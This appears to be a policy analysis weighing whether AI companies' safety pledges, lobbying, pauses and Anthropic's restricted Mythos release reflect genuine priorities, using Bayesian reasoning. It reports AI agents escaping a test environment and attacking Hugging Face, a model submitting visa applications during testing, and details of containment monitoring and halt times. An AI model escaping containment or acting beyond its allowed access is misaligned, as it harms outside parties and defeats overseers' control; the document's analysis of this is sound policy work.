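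Anthropic (2026) gave Public First Action $40 million and barred the group from using it to influence elections. The restriction may not change much, because the gift can free other donors' money for campaigns. If the group would otherwise have spent $20 million of that money on public education, a $20 million gift for that purpose frees the same amount for campaigns. Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios. An observer should therefore count Anthropic's gift as at least partial support for Public First's candidates.

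The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records that the networks spent $21.3 million on his primary. Stan puts the total at about $23 million, with some $15 million of it supporting Bores. The spending shows what each network wanted, but the result reveals little about whether voters wanted AI regulation, because Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

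A group that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped to fund spent more than $8 million against a co-author of a law that OpenAI says it supported. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it and that it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates. Later that month, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give more, according to a message obtained by the New York Times and reported by Stan in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026). He called the super PAC a distraction for the company and had earlier said that he disagreed with some of its spending.

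Brockman's gift is separate from OpenAI's lobbying, and some OpenAI employees gave to the other side. But employees, investors and legislators have good reason to ask what a company's leaders want, because those leaders decide whether to keep its promises. Five months after telling staff he would stop giving, Brockman co-signed OpenAI's proposal for limits on AI capability. Anyone judging what he would do if a law imposed such limits has to consider both the $25 million gift and the proposal.

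### Whether the rules burden smaller rivals

Support for regulation can be self-interested too, since a rule may hurt a company's rivals more than the company itself. Pielemeier and colleagues include Cohere, a smaller developer that sells mainly to businesses, among the competitors that have objected to the large labs' calls for regulation. People who suspect the labs' motives describe those calls as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

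The state laws impose their most extensive duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so they don't fit the simplest version of the charge, that large labs want rules small ones can't afford.

The companies' requests also don't fit the theory that they want regulation to crush small competitors, because those requests would narrow the rules' coverage. In 2024 Anthropic asked California to let an agency raise the threshold for coverage, so that the law would apply to fewer models. It also wanted a fine-tuned model to count as new only if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Lehane likewise wants federal requirements to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier.

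The charge is more plausible for companies just above the threshold. A $5 million audit would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue 1% of that revenue, but would cost one with $50 billion only 0.01%. A growing company could therefore face its heaviest burden relative to revenue just as it became a serious competitor.

Rules can also burden large rivals that lack a practice the supporting company already follows. A state law that requires a safety framework creates little new work for Anthropic, which has had one since 2023. Its head of state policy told WIRED that SB 315 would set "a baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet". This could slow a careless competitor, which would help both Anthropic and the public.

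Anthropic would benefit commercially in a clearer way from some of its other requests. It wants tighter export controls on advanced chips and measures to stop competitors from training their models on Claude's answers. There are security arguments for both, but both would also hold back Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic on price. These requests deserve less credit than its request for an agency that could block Anthropic's own models. The leading lab's models would usually be the first to reach a dangerous level, so such an agency might delay Anthropic before it delayed anyone else.

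### The call to slow down and the antitrust suit

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for slower frontier development. He wanted AI companies to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to check whether the companies were keeping their safety commitments, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Anthropic also proposes an international body that could slow or pause releases. For AI that improves itself, Anthropic suggests a treaty with China modelled on the Cold War agreements that limited nuclear weapons.

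Companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

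The subscribers' complaint makes sense. If every lab delays its next model by six months, customers pay the same price for an older product, while the labs spend less on competing and the leading lab keeps its lead. But the subscribers have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and executives can make similar public statements without one. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would reduce competition.

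Private talks carry more legal risk than essays. Rubio-Licht cites a CNN report that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint body to test models before release. Competitors in many industries lawfully set common safety standards, but an understanding about release dates would be much harder to defend. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the problem for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

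A lab might request an antitrust waiver because it would slow down only if its rivals did, or because it wants to form a cartel. The waiver's terms would help distinguish these motives. A lab concerned about risk could accept government observers at every meeting and a ban on discussing prices, but those conditions would make the waiver nearly useless to a lab that wanted a cartel.

Antitrust law explains only why companies hesitate to act together. Any lab can delay its own model without permission, as Anthropic did when it paused general releases of new advanced models on 30 November. If a lab says it can't slow down without a waiver, an observer should ask which precautions it has taken alone.

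### One promise and two letters

SB 1047 lets readers directly compare a promise with lobbying on the same practice. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy, including a pause if its safeguards fell behind. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a similar safety plan. It would also have let the state sue if a plan didn't give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, even before any harm occurred.

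In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic called its own policy "a reasonable burden" for companies that could afford to train such models. It also said it did "not believe that the private sector has adequate incentives" to manage catastrophic risks. But it asked legislators to remove the state's power over what a company's safety plan contained. The state could still sue a company that failed to publish or carry out its plan, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe happened, courts would consider the plan's quality in deciding whether the company was liable.

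Anthropic's reasons were that its policy was less than a year old and that applying it to a first product had exposed many ambiguities. It feared that the state would lock the industry into poor practices, so it wanted companies to be "free to iterate and learn". After legislators adopted many of its amendments and rejected many others, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. It would have had no reason to write that if it had wanted only to defeat the bill.

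The letter was also a better guide to Anthropic's later conduct than the company's policy was. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which leaves the contents of frameworks mostly to developers, and later dropped its general promise to pause. A reader of both documents in 2024 could have concluded that Anthropic would keep publishing a framework and might well change its contents.

OpenAI's letter on the same bill fits preemption better. The company cited its voluntary commitments to the White House as part of the federal progress that it said made a state law unnecessary, and it proposed no amendments. A preference for federal law is reasonable if the company is working for one. OpenAI named three federal bills it supported, but by its own description they would have backed a government institute, widened access to AI research and paid for education, none of which would have required OpenAI to keep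 its promises.

By 2026 OpenAI was asking lawmakers to require more than it promised to do itself. On 13 May it supported the yearly audits in SB 315, but in a compliance framework published 15 days later it said only that it "may solicit" outside advice. OpenAI may be willing to accept audits only if its competitors must have them too. That is a legitimate condition, but OpenAI earns no credit for leadership until it hires an auditor before the law requires one.

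An observer can apply this test to a new promise by finding a bill that would require the same practice and checking what the company asked for while the bill was still undecided. The promise deserves more credit if the company supported the requirement, or proposed amendments that would still have bound it. It deserves less if the company opposed any binding version and gave its own promise as the reason. If the company asked to remain free to change the practice, the observer should expect it to make changes.

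## Three announcements judged on all the evidence

A company with a good record may lobby against a law that would bind it, and another may make an expensive promise that nobody can verify. An observer therefore needs a way to weigh conflicting signs. The earlier evidence supplies seven checks.

| Check | What suggests voluntary leadership |
|---|---|
| Excess over the expected floor | The promise demands much more than the law probably will |
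| Lead time | The practice starts before legislators publish a text requiring it |
| Cost | The company gives up more than it gains in sales, reputation or avoided lawsuits |
| Means of verification | Outsiders can tell if the company breaks the promise |
| Past record | The company has kept similarly hard promises |
| Lobbying | The company supports making the same practice compulsory |
| Persistence | The company keeps the promise when it becomes expensive or the legal threat recedes |

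The excess, reduced by the chance that the company breaks its word, measures what a promise adds. Together, the seven checks help show what the company cares about.

### Combining the signs

Bayes' rule gives a simple way to combine the checks. The observer starts with the odds that a lab would have acted without outside pressure. Odds of 3 to 1, for example, mean a probability of 75%. For each sign, the observer then estimates how much more common it is among labs that would have acted anyway than among labs that wouldn't. This figure is the likelihood ratio, and

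new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If 60% of the first group and 30% of the second would make a certain promise, the ratio is 2. A ratio below 1 counts against the lab, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing.

Suppose a lab promises expensive yearly audits when no legislature is considering them, and names the auditor and the publication date. The lab has dropped a costly promise before, has taken no position on compulsory audits, and hasn't yet faced pressure to abandon this one. The calculation below uses illustrative ratios and even starting odds.

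| Sign | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1 |
| Large excess over the expected floor | 2 | 2 |
| Long lead time | 2 | 4 |
| High cost | 2 | 8 |
| Named auditor and publication date | 1.5 | 12 |
| Earlier promise dropped | 0.5 | 6 |
| No position on compulsory audits | 1 | 6 |
| Persistence not yet known | 1 | 6 |

Odds of 6 to 1 mean a probability of 86%, but that is too high. The excess is large and the lead time is long because no audit bill existed when the lab made its promise, so multiplying by 2 for each counts that fact twice. Counting it once halves the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. If the lead time adds a little information of its own, a joint ratio of 3 instead of 4 might be fair, which would give 82%.

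The starting probability matters as much as any sign. An observer who initially gave the lab a 20% chance of acting without pressure would end at 43%, even after counting the shared cause only once.

### The White House pledge

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety pledge with President Trump. Its title, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, though the White House also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies should set up:

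1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the rest and receives reports from the auditors.

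The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless. Trump called the pledge "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it included no penalty or enforcement mechanism.

The pledge had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed. By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

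Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor. The promise about the board meeting is almost impossible to break, because a company that holds no meeting can say it aimed to hold one. The internal standards are also weak evidence, since each company can set its own.

#### Congress on the day of the signing

The threat of a federal law had risen and fallen within the month. In mid-September, senators were negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two days after that report, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of a law before the November elections was essentially gone. On the morning of the signing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI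 safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a bill before the elections.

The same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop. Warner's office said that Senator Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). That blocked the bill, but it didn't lose a vote, and one objection isn't evidence of how many senators supported it. The bill had little chance of passing this way whatever the companies did, so the timing is poor evidence that they signed the pledge to stop it.

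The administration was offering the pledge in place of regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president spoke that day of preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. This fits Lyon's account of American environmental policy, in which governments turn to voluntary programmes when a binding rule looks unlikely.

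#### What the pledge adds

The outside audit is the most valuable part. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, so an audit completed in 2027 would be one more than is legally required. It might also be more thorough, since the auditor should assess whether the controls work as well as whether the company followed its own framework. If the first audits finish in 2028, however, the commitment would go much less far beyond the legal requirement.

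The pledge adds less at companies that already had similar arrangements. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees decisions under its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic had already promised a yearly check by a third party. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice and xAI signed only one chapter, so promising outside audits is a bigger change for them.

The best argument for calling the pledge leadership is that six competitors agreed to let outsiders examine their controls even though Congress was about to leave Washington without passing a law and the president opposed one. A promise by one company could not have brought in its most reluctant rivals.

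However, the pledge is the kind of promise that weakened support for strict rules in the survey experiments, because it requires little and all the leading companies signed it. Legislators can now cite it as a reason to do nothing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented the pledge as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation.

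The signatories don't all seem to want that outcome. Amodei stressed that the pledge was only "a start", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used the same phrase. Three weeks earlier, Lehane wrote for OpenAI that industry standards should "complement—not replace" mandatory federal rules. Preemption therefore fits Meta, which rejects government review before release, better than it fits OpenAI or Anthropic. A single probability for all six companies would hide this difference.

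The government continued to press the companies in October, when the task force told them to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their models. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traces the instruction to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. Such demands may make the pledge harder to ignore, but they also make later compliance less voluntary.

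For now, the pledge deserves a little credit for what it may add in 2027, but it is very weak evidence of what the companies care about. A completed audit with published findings, including some that embarrass the audited company, would do the most to change that verdict.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Over the next three months, OpenAI stopped parts of its research four times.

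| When | What OpenAI stopped | Why |
|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | Frontier models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with access to the internet | The breach |
| From 7 August | Work on its unreleased Astra model that fell short of stricter security rules | Tests suggesting that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking |
| Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The breach, the Astra results and rapid progress in research |
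| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited access to the internet |

The Astra decision came first from OpenAI's own rules. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule this out for Astra, which had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI slowed the work because the framework required it.

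The August measures were expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research." The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after the two-week pause. It also extended its monitoring, which now takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. At that rate, monitoring model activity that uses $100 million of computing would cost about $20 million more.

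OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) set out longer-lasting controls. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. Staff must make a safety case and pass a review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

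The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and had to pause the activity if they couldn't. If those targets still apply, an agent could act for an hour before anyone gives the order. That would still be a large improvement on the earlier attack, which lasted about two and a half days, according to California's complaint.

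#### Leadership or repair

OpenAI can make a good case for itself. No American law required it to stop training. It acted on Astra when it couldn't rule out the danger, as its framework had promised, even though that promise had become hard to keep. It then stopped again in September over a much smaller incident than the attack on Hugging Face. A company that wanted only to calm the public could have chosen a less demanding measure.

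One argument against calling this leadership is that OpenAI acted after the breach, to repair controls that had just failed. The company acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began to hack outside systems. If that report is right, OpenAI had a chance to act before the harm and did not take it.

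OpenAI's pause in August, after the breach, is much weaker evidence of its priorities than the same pause would have been in June. Bayes' rule shows how much weaker. Suppose 90% of labs that are concerned about risk would pause after such an attack, and 70% of other labs would too. A concerned lab is then about 1.3 times as likely to pause as another lab, so the pause raises the probability that OpenAI is concerned from 50% to 56%. If nothing had gone wrong, perhaps 30% of concerned labs and 5% of the others would have paused. A concerned lab would then have been 6 times as likely to pause, and the probability would have risen to 86%.

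An observer also should not multiply the odds four times, once for each stoppage, because the July breach helps to explain at least two of them and probably made the company quicker to stop in September as well.

The state's investigation makes the motive harder to judge. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) dates the subpoena to 29 September, nine days after the last pause began, so it can't have caused the pause. But the attorney general had announced a formal investigation of the breach in August, so by late September OpenAI knew that another escape could become evidence against it.

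### Fear of lawsuits and fear of regulation

Expected rules and liability put different kinds of pressure on a company, although critics might describe the pauses as forced by law in either case. A company that expects a new rule can prepare for it, weaken it or help to defeat it, and the pressure ends if the rule fails. Liability comes from laws that already exist, and a company reduces it mainly by not harming people.

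Suppose, for example, that another breach would cost a lab $2 billion in damages and lost business, and better containment would cut the chance of one from 10% to 2%. The containment is worth 0.08 × $2 billion = $160 million to the lab, even if it cares only about profit. That figure wouldn't change if an AI bill were defeated, but it would fall if a law protected labs from lawsuits.

OpenAI faced a real legal risk. Duball describes a class action over the Hugging Face breach, brought under a California law against computer fraud. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI can't escape responsibility by saying its agents acted on their own. Anthropic was worried too, and warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

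Liability gives companies the most reason to take precautions against harms with identifiable victims who can sue. It works badly for the largest catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it owns. A lab worth $1 trillion that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay for at most a fifth of it, so liability would give it too little reason to prevent the rest.

Much of what OpenAI did fits this pattern. Isolating agents from the internet protects other companies from the kind of attack that had just led to a lawsuit. The pattern fits less well with the decision to hold back the largest training run until there is more evidence that the model behaves as intended, since that precaution covers dangers nobody has sued over. Publicly admitting the gap in its monitoring was also a strange choice for a company concerned only with lawsuits, because plaintiffs can quote the admission.

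So anticipatory compliance is a poor explanation for the pauses, which went well beyond what any American statute on AI required. Liability explains many of them well. The pauses probably made people outside the company safer, but they are only slightly favourable evidence of OpenAI's priorities. The Astra decision is the most favourable because it followed a rule OpenAI had written for itself years earlier.

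Internal messages from August and September would do most to settle the question. OpenAI deserves more credit if they show executives stopping the work because they didn't trust the containment, and less if they show the company's lawyers pressing for the pauses while its researchers wanted to continue. California's lawsuit may make some of those messages public.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

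In April 2026, Anthropic let only selected technology partners use its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. It wanted them to fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. This is the clearest of the three cases because the decision didn't follow a disaster.

No American law required Anthropic to limit the release. SB 53 leaves that decision to the company, and the European duty to reduce serious risks doesn't explain a restriction in the United States. If an informed observer in April saw a 5% chance that the American government would require such a restriction within the year, Anthropic's decision exceeded the expected floor by 0.95.

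Washington became interested in blocking dangerous models afterwards, partly because of Mythos. The Senate draft that included this power surfaced five months later, so Anthropic can't have been copying it, though the company may have hoped to influence later rules.

#### What Anthropic gave up and what it gained

The cost of the decision is harder to establish than its timing. Anthropic lost sales to everyone outside the group of partners. Its net loss is the value of those sales minus what the partners paid, which may have been a lot, and any revenue from serving customers of other models with the computing power that a general release would have needed.

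Anthropic also had three things to gain:

- **Reputation.** Holding back a model because it is too good at hacking advertises both caution and technical skill. That was useful to a company heading for the stock market. Basu reports that its leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.
- **Lower liability.** If criminals had used Mythos in a major attack, the victims might have sued.
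- **Access to government.** A model that mattered to national security gave officials a reason to talk to the company again after the president's February order against its products.

The following figures, in millions of dollars, are invented to show how much the verdict depends on quantities that only Anthropic could estimate. In both columns, an attack would cost the company $2 billion, and the restriction reduces the chance of one by either 2 or 5 percentage points.

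| | Small gains | Large gains |
|---|---|---|
| Sales forgone, after subtractions | 200 | 200 |
| Lower liability | 40 | 100 |
| Reputation | 30 | 100 |
| Access to government | 10 | 50 |
| Cost that the gains don't explain | 120 | −50 |

If the gains were small, Anthropic gave up $120 million for safety, and an indifferent lab would probably have released the model. A likelihood ratio of 4 would be reasonable, which raises even odds to a probability of 80%. If the gains were large, the restriction made commercial sense, and many indifferent labs would have done the same. A ratio of 1.2 gives a probability of only 55%.

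The relevant gains are those Anthropic expected in April, whatever happened later. If it hoped for an easier relationship with the government, it was soon disappointed. In June the government used export controls to limit who could use Mythos, and The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) observed that the White House was willing to regulate Anthropic despite favouring deregulation in general. These later events don't show what Anthropic expected, but it was still in open conflict with the administration and had little reason to count on the administration's gratitude.

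#### The other checks

Anthropic's record is mixed. It had delayed its first chatbot in similar circumstances, which suggests a consistent policy. But two months before it decided to restrict Mythos, it had dropped its general promise to pause and its commitment to keep assessing cyberattacks. Because no written promise required the restriction, the choice was more clearly voluntary than OpenAI's decision on Astra, but Anthropic was also free to choose differently next time. It did pause general releases of new advanced models in November, though by then the threat of legislation had returned.

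A weakness of any restricted release is that outsiders can't easily check whether the model is as dangerous as its developer claims. Critics can therefore say that Anthropic was selling scarce access to a few large customers and calling it caution. The partners could have contradicted an exaggerated claim, but they benefited from having the model before their competitors.

The restriction's benefit to the public also depended on how soon other developers caught up. Lehane cites Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which AI can help repair important systems before attackers have equally powerful tools. By 7 August OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, so Anthropic's partners may have had only about four months before the next such model. Four months is long enough to fix many flaws, although users often install the repairs late.

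Anthropic later asked for a federal agency that could block the company's own models, which supports a favourable reading. But Anthropic's draft bill set a narrow test for using that power, so the ratio for this sign should be only a little above 1.

The evidence makes the Mythos restriction the best example of voluntary leadership among the three, though it also came with a sizeable commercial benefit. Anticipatory compliance explains almost none of it. Liability may explain some of it, since the company had reason to fear an attack even without a new statute.

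The verdict depends most on whether Anthropic could have sold Mythos widely in April. If it had enough computing power and customers ready to pay, it gave up significant revenue by restricting access. If it could barely serve the partners it chose, it gave up almost nothing, and the restriction would be weak evidence of its priorities, even if it did a lot of good.
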